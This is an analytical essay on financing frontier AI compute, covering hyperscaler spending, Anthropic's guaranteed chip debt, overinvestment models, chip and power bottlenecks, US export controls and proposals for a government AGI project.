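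That quarter makes Alphabet look somewhat worse off than it is. About $17 billion of cash went on things like inventory, taxes and bills that customers hadn't yet paid. Over the first nine months of 2026, the company invested $132 billion and took in $127 billion, a much smaller gap. But it plans to spend another $63–73 billion before the end of the year.

Alphabet also has less freedom to stop spending than its yearly plans suggest. At the end of September it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. The total is more than all the assets on its balance sheet and about six times its operating cash flow over the past year.

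Some data centres hardly show up in capital expenditure. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion, and partners will cover the rest. Meta will then pay rent, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

### How much of this serves frontier labs?

The hyperscalers' published totals don't show how much of their investment serves frontier labs. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter. AWS also rents computers to banks, shops and government agencies, so even the $51.1 billion is far above the amount spent on frontier AI.

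The labs' growth gives a rough idea of how much of the hyperscalers' investment goes to them. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 3 to 4 GW that OpenAI may add in 2026 would cost roughly $120–155 billion, or 16–21% of the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to invest. The hyperscalers' part of that cost is smaller because other companies own some of the capacity, but OpenAI is only one lab. The five leading labs account for just under 40% of the world's AI chips, and the same share of the $730 billion would be about $290 billion. That is probably too high because some of the planned investment is unrelated to AI.

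A plausible figure is therefore between $150 billion and $290 billion, including the labs that Alphabet and Meta own. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence on its October earnings call. Both presented the spending as an investment in a fast-growing cloud business. AWS sales rose 39% in a year, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and Google Cloud more than doubled. Ordinary customers thus help pay for an industry that frontier labs can draw on, and those customers could take over some of the capacity if a lab failed.

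### How Anthropic finances chips it doesn't own

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, none of which Anthropic itself borrowed.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a company that exists only for this purpose. It borrows from investors led by the asset manager Apollo, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. The racks are collateral, so the lenders can seize them if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive,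 so they never have much more money at stake than there is equipment to seize.

The debt has three layers, or tranches, with different claims on the money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for only $12 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would be owed $30 billion. They would receive the $12 billion from the sale, Broadcom would pay them the other $18 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom's exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease instead of having the racks sold.

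This guarantee makes the loans much cheaper. At the B rate, the A2 tranche would cost another 2.75% of $24 billion, or $660 million, a year. Epoch AI notes that the guarantee could be worth at most that much, because A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before B lenders.

Anthropic therefore has a yearly bill instead of an enormous purchase. Repaying the whole debt in equal payments over five years, at an average of 6% interest, would take about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's revenue when it announced the plan, but by May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion.

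Five projects have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf supplies the land, power connection and buildings. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished space for ten years and provides it to Anthropic. Google has promised lenders that if Fluidstack stops paying, it will pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charge 7.75% on the site's $3.2 billion of debt, perhaps because construction could run late and Google's promise has limits.

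The chip and building loans total roughly $35–45 billion per gigawatt, about what Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt costs. Lenders have therefore provided nearly all of the money, and Anthropic has contributed mainly its promise to pay rent.

Broadcom and Google take these risks to sell chips. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, call Broadcom's guarantee a risky way to boost demand, because Broadcom has less money to fall back on than Nvidia, which has used similar methods. Broadcom now wants to do this again on a larger scale. TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* describes a further round for Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* puts it at up to $100 billion, for Anthropic and other companies.

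The larger version would include about $30 billion of junior debt, nearly seven times the B tranche in the original deal. If investors buy it without a guarantee, they will show much more confidence in AI labs than they have so far. Such deals can also run into trouble, as Gardizy reports in *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At the price of the original deal, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion.

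### What selling shares can add

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, which makes shares a good way to cover early losses. Anthropic filed for a share sale in the autumn of 2026, and the much smaller MiniMax and Z.ai have already listed. Among the hyperscalers, Alphabet sold new stock in the third quarter instead of buying back its own shares, and Meta says it will create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work.

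But selling shares can't pay for most of what Anthropic has promised to buy. If investors bought a tenth of a lab valued at $1 trillion, they would provide $100 billion, about a ninth of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments. The rest has to come from customers, who already cover most of Anthropic's costs. In the third quarter, its operating loss was $567 million, while its compute and infrastructure alone cost $9.9 billion. The money from a share sale would mostly be a reserve that reassures lenders and landlords.

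Some of the shareholders are also suppliers. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income outside its normal operations, mainly because its Anthropic investments had risen in value. Its net income for the quarter was $62.6 billion. The rise in value doesn't give Amazon cash to buy chips until it sells the shares, and a decline in Anthropic's business would hurt Amazon as both an investor and a supplier.

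### Why companies may be building too much

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, gives a reason to expect companies to invest more than the technology is worth. It models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each company improves its own chances by investing more, but this reduces its rivals' chances, and the company has no reason to take that into account.

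A simple textbook contest shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose *n* identical companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A company that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *X* can expect a profit of

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *X*) − *x*.

Each company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When all *n* companies do this for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With four companies and a prize of $1 trillion, that is $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion in total. If all four spent a tenth as much, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, but a company that made this cut alone would have only about a 3% chance.

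Real data centres do useful work whoever wins, so AI investment isn't pure waste as it would be in this example. The BIS paper uses data from company accounts and published deals to compare investment with the level that would be best for society. In its cautious baseline, investment is about 1.5 times that level, rising to about three times if falling prices attract few extra customers. If the baseline ratio applied to the hyperscalers' $730 billion, about $240 billion would be excess. It is hard to know in advance how much AI people will want to buy at lower prices, so the finding that companies invest too much is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

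Debt makes the excess dangerous. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies forced to sell it in a bust would push down its price and add to one another's losses. The BIS paper finds that these losses grow with debt, that rushing to invest early makes a bust more likely, and that one company's failure can spread to others. It could spread through Broadcom's guarantee, for example. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, other labs would have little use for its racks. Broadcom would have to make its largest payments when the racks had lost most of their value and its own chip sales were falling.

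### What the spending says about expected profits

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat the same boom as evidence of what companies expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were forecast to roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. In their economic model, the increase in investment projected through 2027 makes sense if AI companies become about 2.7 times as productive.

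They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If the two years are independent, there is a one-in-four chance of no further jump and a one-in-four chance of two. By 2030 the American economy would have grown by an additional 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI would make up between 8% and 39% of it. Companies could afford far more computing than they can now at the top of that range, but many of their current commitments would look reckless at the bottom.

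The BIS contest offers a different explanation for the same spending. A company may invest heavily because it fears losing to its rivals, even if it doubts that the industry as a whole will earn the money back. If so, estimates of expected productivity based on investment are too high. The spending would then show that executives think they would lose a lot by falling behind, and it would be weaker evidence that AI will make everyone richer.

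Shareholders became more doubtful in October 2026. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13% and wiping about $500 billion off the company's market value. Weak growth in its search business was part of the reason. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it reported disappointing sales and a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow. But shares in two other companies that spend heavily on AI rose after their results, Microsoft's by about 4% and Meta's by more than 5%.

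Epoch AI concluded in August, before these falls, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is that investors agreed to much of Anthropic's debt before the company's revenue took off. The later bad news doesn't overturn that conclusion, since Alphabet still raised $41 billion in the quarter that upset its shareholders. But most of the lending for Anthropic's buildout depended on guarantees from Broadcom or Google. Only $4.5 billion of the chip debt had no such guarantee, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, is now borrowing to build its own data centres. The evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion much more strongly for the next year or so than for 2029.

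### When governments would have to pay

Parker and colleagues want their framework to help governments and companies judge when each way of paying for AI makes sense. Private investors' limits become clearer when the illustrative project's yearly rent is converted into the equipment behind it. At $13.5 billion a year in rent and $38 billion in building costs per gigawatt, the project would need the following:

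| Year | The project's yearly compute bill | Capacity | Cost to build that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $150 billion | 11 GW | $420 billion |
| 2028 | $450 billion | 33 GW | $1.3 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.35 trillion | 100 GW | $3.8 trillion |

The project uses about $140 billion of equipment in 2026, so the growth in 2027 would require another $280 billion, well within what the industry expects to invest. Growth in 2028 would require about $850 billion, most of what the four hyperscalers may spend on all their customers in 2027. In 2029 the project would need another $2.5 trillion of equipment, about twice Otto's forecast for the whole sector in 2027. Private investors might still provide that much if AI were already earning trillions of dollars. Otherwise the project would have to grow more slowly or find a government willing to pay.

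A government might have to pay much earlier if the project had nothing to sell. All of Anthropic's loans depend on rent, which Anthropic needs income from customers to pay. A lab would lose much of that income if it kept its best model to itself because the model was too dangerous to release. A lab that built a superintelligence for a single state's army and ministries would also lose much of it, unless the state paid for the work. A long-term government contract might be enough to secure loans, because lenders could treat it much as they treated Anthropic's lease.

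Private funding could also stop halfway through, after a project had spent hundreds of billions of dollars without producing a superintelligence. A government that wanted to continue would have to replace the missing money quickly, before the lab's staff left and its creditors sold the chips. But in the kind of bust that the BIS paper describes, a state with cash might be able to buy data centres for much less than private investors had paid to build them.

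## What does a rich buyer need besides money?

A state with $100 billion and no AI industry could pay for a two-gigawatt data centre, at $38 billion per gigawatt, and have $24 billion left for power plants, staff and running costs. If it started building in December 2026, the site would probably open in early 2029, because a data centre on this scale takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI may have more than twice the site's capacity by the end of 2026, when construction would only be starting. The state would also depend on a few foreign companies for its chips, and perhaps on the US government for permission to buy them.

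### Chips and memory

The American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon lead the design of AI chips, but other companies manufacture the main components. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies, which do the calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic dies at high speed. TSMC then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging.

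Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's component supply the four designers use, and a related Epoch AI analysis estimates what each component costs them.

| Component | Makers | Share of component costs, late 2025 | Share of supply used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 63% | Nearly all, second half of 2025 |
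| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 15% | 80–85%, late 2025 |
| Logic dies | TSMC | 13% | About 11%, 2024–2025 |
| Other parts | Various | 10% | No estimate |

Paying more works best for getting logic dies. Makers of phones and PCs use much of the same manufacturing capacity, so an AI chip designer can get more of it by outbidding them. This will become harder as AI takes a larger share of the most advanced production lines.

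Paying more works much less well for memory. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the machines. The state could make the same offer, but it would have to wait for the new lines. It would also be bidding against very rich companies. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, and doubling the price of memory would have added roughly $30 billion to that. Nvidia's data centre business alone took in about $51 billion in one quarter of that year, so a bidding war would mostly make memory more expensive for everyone.

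The state's quickest option is to buy finished chips, probably from Nvidia. But Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, more than the state's entire budget. Its commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia would value the state as a customer, but it has little reason to move the state ahead of buyers who order every quarter.

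Building a chip factory would take too long. The most advanced factories print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. TSMC, which already knew how to make the chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A state starting from nothing would probably take longer, however much it paid. It could design its own chip and have TSMC make it, but it would still need the same memory and packaging as everyone else.

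The state also has to decide when to buy its chips. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, waiting two years gets the state about 2.2 times as much computing for its money. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Ideally, then, the state would buy its chips just before the building was ready. But while memory is scarce, a buyer who hasn't reserved chips well in advance may not get any.

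### Power and construction

With cooling and other overheads, a two-gigawatt site needs about 2.3 GW of electricity at full load. Gas-fired plants with that capacity would cost about $2.5 billion, based on Berg and Ho's estimate of the cost per gigawatt. The state can easily afford this, but a few manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers have faced waits of several years. New grid connections can take years too, because the utility may have to build power lines and substations first.

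A state has an advantage over a company in getting permits and electricity. It can issue its own permits, put its data centre at the front of the queue for a grid connection, or give it the output of an existing power station. Other users would then have less electricity, which could be unpopular.

Money can also shorten the wait if somebody has a power connection to sell. TeraWulf, which hosts some of Anthropic's chips at Lake Mariner, was a bitcoin miner that already had a large power supply. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in about four months by moving into an empty factory and bringing in portable gas turbines. That site was much smaller than two gigawatts, so the state might get only a first building running within months and still wait two years for the rest.

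### Researchers and what they know

Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them work for companies that can afford to keep them. In May 2026, Anthropic had annual revenue of roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI. The state could pay 200 researchers $10 million a year each, or $2 billion a year in total, for several years, but the labs could match its offers.

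Researchers also want chips to work with. When Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". A researcher who joined the imaginary state in early 2027 would have no large cluster to use for two years unless the state rented one.

Even with money, people and chips, catching up takes time. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though it used much of this to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Meta's approach was less than a year old then and may yet work, but a state without Meta's engineers or data centres shouldn't expect to catch up faster.

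Much of what researchers know has never been published, such as which experiments failed, how to mix the training data, and how to keep a run going when some of its 100,000 chips break. Labs have little reason to sell this knowledge. The state could try to rediscover it. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives a rough idea of the cost, and the state could afford that several times over. But researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, so ten times as many chips won't get the work done in a tenth of the time.

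### What American export controls allow

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American export controls. The rules can cover an advanced chip made anywhere in the world if it has certain links to American technology (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026), so a buyer can't avoid them just by choosing chips made in Taiwan.

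Needing a licence is not the same as being banned. The Bureau can approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In December 2026, the main rules for advanced AI chips are as follows:

| Buyer | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or with its ultimate parent there | Yes, wherever the chips are going |
| A buyer in another country on the relevant US lists of concern | Yes, unless the country is also on certain lists of trusted partners |
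| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the company or its ultimate parent is based in the United States |
| A buyer in most other countries | Generally not, unless its data centre will supply significant computing power to companies in the first row |

The rules changed several times in 2026. In January, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for licensing some chip sales to China. A seller can ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from American customers. In May, the Bureau confirmed in guidance that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they operate outside China, Mondaq reported. In July, it eased the rules for the United Arab Emirates, but only approved companies there can get advanced chips without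 a licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The biggest change took effect on 19 November. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't have bought. The Bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the seller knows will provide a Chinese company with significant computing power. It also adds the licence requirement for Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. The rule follows an executive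 order in calling AI "Super Intelligence", but it also covers chips for ordinary AI models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

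or slightly more than a megawatt's worth. The imaginary state would pass it by renting Chinese companies less than a thousandth of its data centre. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

Who owns a data centre can matter as much as where it is. If the imaginary state were Brazil, it would need a licence to fill its own data centre with Nvidia chips. Microsoft could do the same in Brazil without a licence, as long as the seller met the reporting requirements. The state could not escape the controls by designing its own chips, because the November rule also makes it harder for a manufacturer such as TSMC to show that a chip from a designer in these countries falls outside them.

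Money doesn't reliably speed up a licence. Rich Gulf buyers waited until November 2025 for one important approval, despite a friendly US administration, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. A state that needs no licence today could need one later, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The state could spend two years on a building and then need a licence to equip it.

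The November rule formally cancelled a January 2025 rule that had created an export control category for the weights of some advanced AI models. The government had never enforced the January rule.

### Ways round the limits

Renting compute abroad is the fastest way to start. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. If the whole price were for Colossus 1, each H100's worth of computing would cost about $5.70 an hour, nearly twice the top of the range that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. The real figure is lower because the price includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. At $15 billion a year, the state's $100 billion would last less than seven years.

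A buyer that rents computing power doesn't have to wait for a building, but the owner and the host government can still cut it off. The November rule shows how quickly this can happen. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of China's overseas demand is in Southeast Asia, and much of that capacity now depends on American licences. A state on good terms with Washington faces less risk, but it would still be unwise to keep its only copy of a model on rented machines.

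The state's whole $100 billion would buy a tenth of a frontier lab worth $1 trillion. The state would get a share of the profits and perhaps early access to models, but no control over the lab, and the US government could block the purchase or limit the investor's access on national security grounds. This may still be the best use of the money for a state that mainly wants to share in the wealth from AI, but it does very little for one that fears depending on the United States.

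Open-weight models cost nothing to download, and the best are only months behind the closed ones. The state could run one on its own chips and train it further, and the developer couldn't take it back. But the developer can withhold the next one. The weights also don't come with the training data or a record of the failed experiments, so a state that can improve a downloaded model may still be unable to build its successor. Still, with an open model and rented chips, new staff could start work years before the state's own data centre opened.

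Hiring a whole team is the most direct way to get unpublished know-how. People who have already trained a frontier model together know which ideas to skip, and they could start on rented chips in the country where they already live. They can't legally bring their old employer's code or confidential documents, and what they remember goes out of date as other labs make progress. They can also leave, so a state that wants to keep the ability to build models has to get them to train local researchers, which takes years and gives the team less time for its own work.

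Theft is the only one of these routes that could give the state the weights of a leading closed model without the owner's consent. But the state would still need chips and know-how, and its copy would fall behind as soon as the victim released a better model. Getting caught would also hurt this state more than one that makes its own chips, because the US government could refuse it licences for new chips and American companies could stop renting chips to it. It might then have too little computing power to make much use of the stolen model.

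## What could the United States government add?

The US government faces few of the obstacles that would slow a rich latecomer. American companies design the leading chips and train the leading models, and the government writes the export rules. Its money alone wouldn't add much, because four American companies already plan to invest nearly three times an Apollo-sized sum in 2026. But it could combine chips that rival labs now use separately, give a project priority for supplies, protect it from spies, and keep funding it if investors stopped.

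### Who has proposed a national project

In *The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the government to work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to government order, so the state wouldn't have to own the labs.

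Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement is more about security and command than money. He thinks a private company can't protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He expects the government to act late and then very fast, as it did with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein's warning letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

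Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed yet, but private investors have put up far more money since 2024 than most people expected. This weakens his argument that Congress would probably have to be involved because the investment would run into the trillions, but not his security argument, which doesn't depend on who pays.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by urging Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which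 requires suppliers to fill those orders before all others. It did not name a sum. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins instead with a proposal for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions.

In 2025, Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, studied what it would take to protect such a project and found serious security weaknesses in both labs and data centres.

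### What the government has funded

The nearest thing to a national AI project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. By November 2026 it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer called Lux, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The projects use AI for work such as simulating the electricity grid and speeding up the design of nuclear plants, and they aren't attempts to build a superintelligence, despite the official "Super Intelligence" label.

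The main Genesis awards come to about $770 million. The government announced $320 million in December 2025, mostly for shared computing and models, and followed it with a research round of about $293 million, according to FedScoop. The largest award in that round was $60 million over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics. In October 2026 the government added $159 million, as Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Anthropic spent about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Companies and other partners have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in tools and computing, about three times what the government has awarded.

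Other figures for Genesis are higher. The $5 billion in the headline of Burt (2026), *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, would be about 2% of one Apollo-sized year. According to Skinner, the Pentagon also expects to commit over $1.3 billion to Genesis's science challenges in fiscal 2027.

The executive order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26. Genesis now has 33. IFP also notes that industry spends so much more on computing that the Department of Energy might do better coordinating others' work than trying to lead.

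### How Epoch AI sized a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the government could manage by the end of 2027 if it spent as generously as it did in the Apollo years. They assumed it would spend 0.8% of GDP, which was $244 billion at the time, in each of three years. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assumed that the computing power each dollar buys would grow 30% a year. Three years of spending would then buy 3.99 times as much computing as the first year alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²).

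They also assumed that the project would train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. These are less precise, but an H100 can process them twice as fast. A run of 100 days at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed would therefore perform

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho then checked this against the trend in Nvidia's sales. American AI hardware was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and they projected another $230 billion a year. If one project got most of it, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. They calculated that a 100-day run on these chips would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The speed assumptions from the first method give a lower result:

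27 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They thought a project on this scale would put training runs about two years ahead of schedule.

The power estimate is the weakest step. At full load, 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 GW, including cooling. Berg and Ho reduce this to 7.4 GW by assuming that newer chips are much more efficient and that utilisation is 40%. But 40% is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, and a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. If the chips instead draw 71% of their maximum power, the figure used in Epoch AI's 2026 cost estimate, the cluster needs about 13 GW.

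Berg and Ho expected 8.8 GW of recently planned gas plants to open in 2027, which would cover their estimate of 7.4 GW but not the higher estimate of 13 GW. They also suggested expanding the site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power that the government would requisition from nearby plants. That would take about 6% of the state's generating capacity on their estimate, or about 18% on the higher one. The government could spread the chips over several sites, but power would still be a much more serious obstacle than Berg and Ho concluded.

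### How the calculation looks in late 2026

| | Epoch AI's national project | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | About $730 billion planned by four hyperscalers |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 27 million by the end of 2027 | About 42 million worldwide, if the 2025 total has grown 2.6-fold |
| Power | 7.4 GW, or about 13 GW at 71% of maximum draw | 5–6 GW forecast for OpenAI alone by the end of the year |
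| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Perhaps 1–2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra |

The four hyperscalers plan to invest about as much in 2026 as Epoch AI's project would have spent in three years. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection of close to $600 billion for AI investment in the United States alone. That is 1.8% of GDP, more than twice the Apollo program's share.

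The giant training run hasn't followed. Based on the rough estimate for Astra, the largest run would have to grow more than a hundredfold by the end of 2027. The industry has the money and the chips, but splits them among several rival labs, millions of customers and many experiments.

If the five leading labs' chips also grew 2.6-fold in 2026 and keep growing at that rate, the labs will together have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by about mid-2027. A 100-day run could then only just finish by the end of the year, if all five labs stopped almost everything else. It would also mean scaling up by two orders of magnitude without most of the usual trial runs. Berg and Ho acknowledge this problem and think it may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. The calculation gives an upper limit on what pooled chips could do, which is well beyond what a sensible project would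 try.

### What a state can add besides cash

The government could add the most by pooling the labs' compute and research results. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, and bring progress forward by about a year even if the government spent nothing extra. The labs could also stop repeating one another's failed experiments. About 90% of a leading lab's research compute goes to work other than final training runs, so sharing results might help more than pooling chips.

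A merged project could easily settle on one wrong idea. The Manhattan Project reduced that risk by paying for several ways of making bomb material at once, which was expensive. Chips moved to a national training run would also stop earning money from customers, and the government would have to replace much of that income, so pooling is much more expensive than it looks.

A priority rating could put the project at the front of the queue for American goods, including Micron's memory and Nvidia's finished chips. The Manhattan Project had a similar power, and the government used the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the government can't order TSMC to put the project first at its packaging lines in Taiwan, or SK Hynix to do so at its memory factories in South Korea. It would have to persuade those companies or their governments. A priority rating also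 wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so everyone behind the project in the queue would wait longer.

Federal help with permits and power could be worth more, especially because the government can lend its own land and use the Defense Production Act to direct energy supplies to the project. It would still have to wait for turbines and deal with local opposition.

Only the state can run full background checks, share secret intelligence about foreign spies and put soldiers around a data centre. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work from sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. That could drive some of them away, and foreign citizens, who do much of the research at American labs, might not get clearance. Such measures can also fail. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and a remote site in the desert, but Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design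 of the plutonium bomb.

Finally, a government can promise to pay for a lab's best model even if the lab decides it is too dangerous to sell. The state could pay to use the model under guard, or pay for safety work while nobody used it. Private customers have little reason to sign such a contract.

### Contracts, guarantees, shares and nationalisation

A long-term contract is the easiest form of support to arrange, because the Pentagon already buys most of its weapons this way. The government pays for work and gets a say in security and delivery, while the lab keeps its owners and other customers. The government can also attach conditions, such as the right to place inspectors inside the lab. But a lab with tens of billions of dollars in private revenue can refuse the contract, which makes it weaker as a means of control.

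The government could also guarantee loans, as Broadcom did for Anthropic's chips. If borrowers defaulted on $500 billion of guaranteed chip loans and the chips sold for about a third of the debt, taxpayers would owe roughly $330 billion, more than a year of Apollo-scale spending. They would probably owe it during a crash, when tax revenue had also fallen. A guarantee suits a project that lacks cheap credit, but it gives the government little control unless the government writes conditions into the loan.

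The government already holds shares in some companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal agencies have used equity, loans, revenue sharing and voting rights in deals with semiconductor and quantum computer makers and critical mineral suppliers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump spoke in June 2026 of making the public partners in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts.

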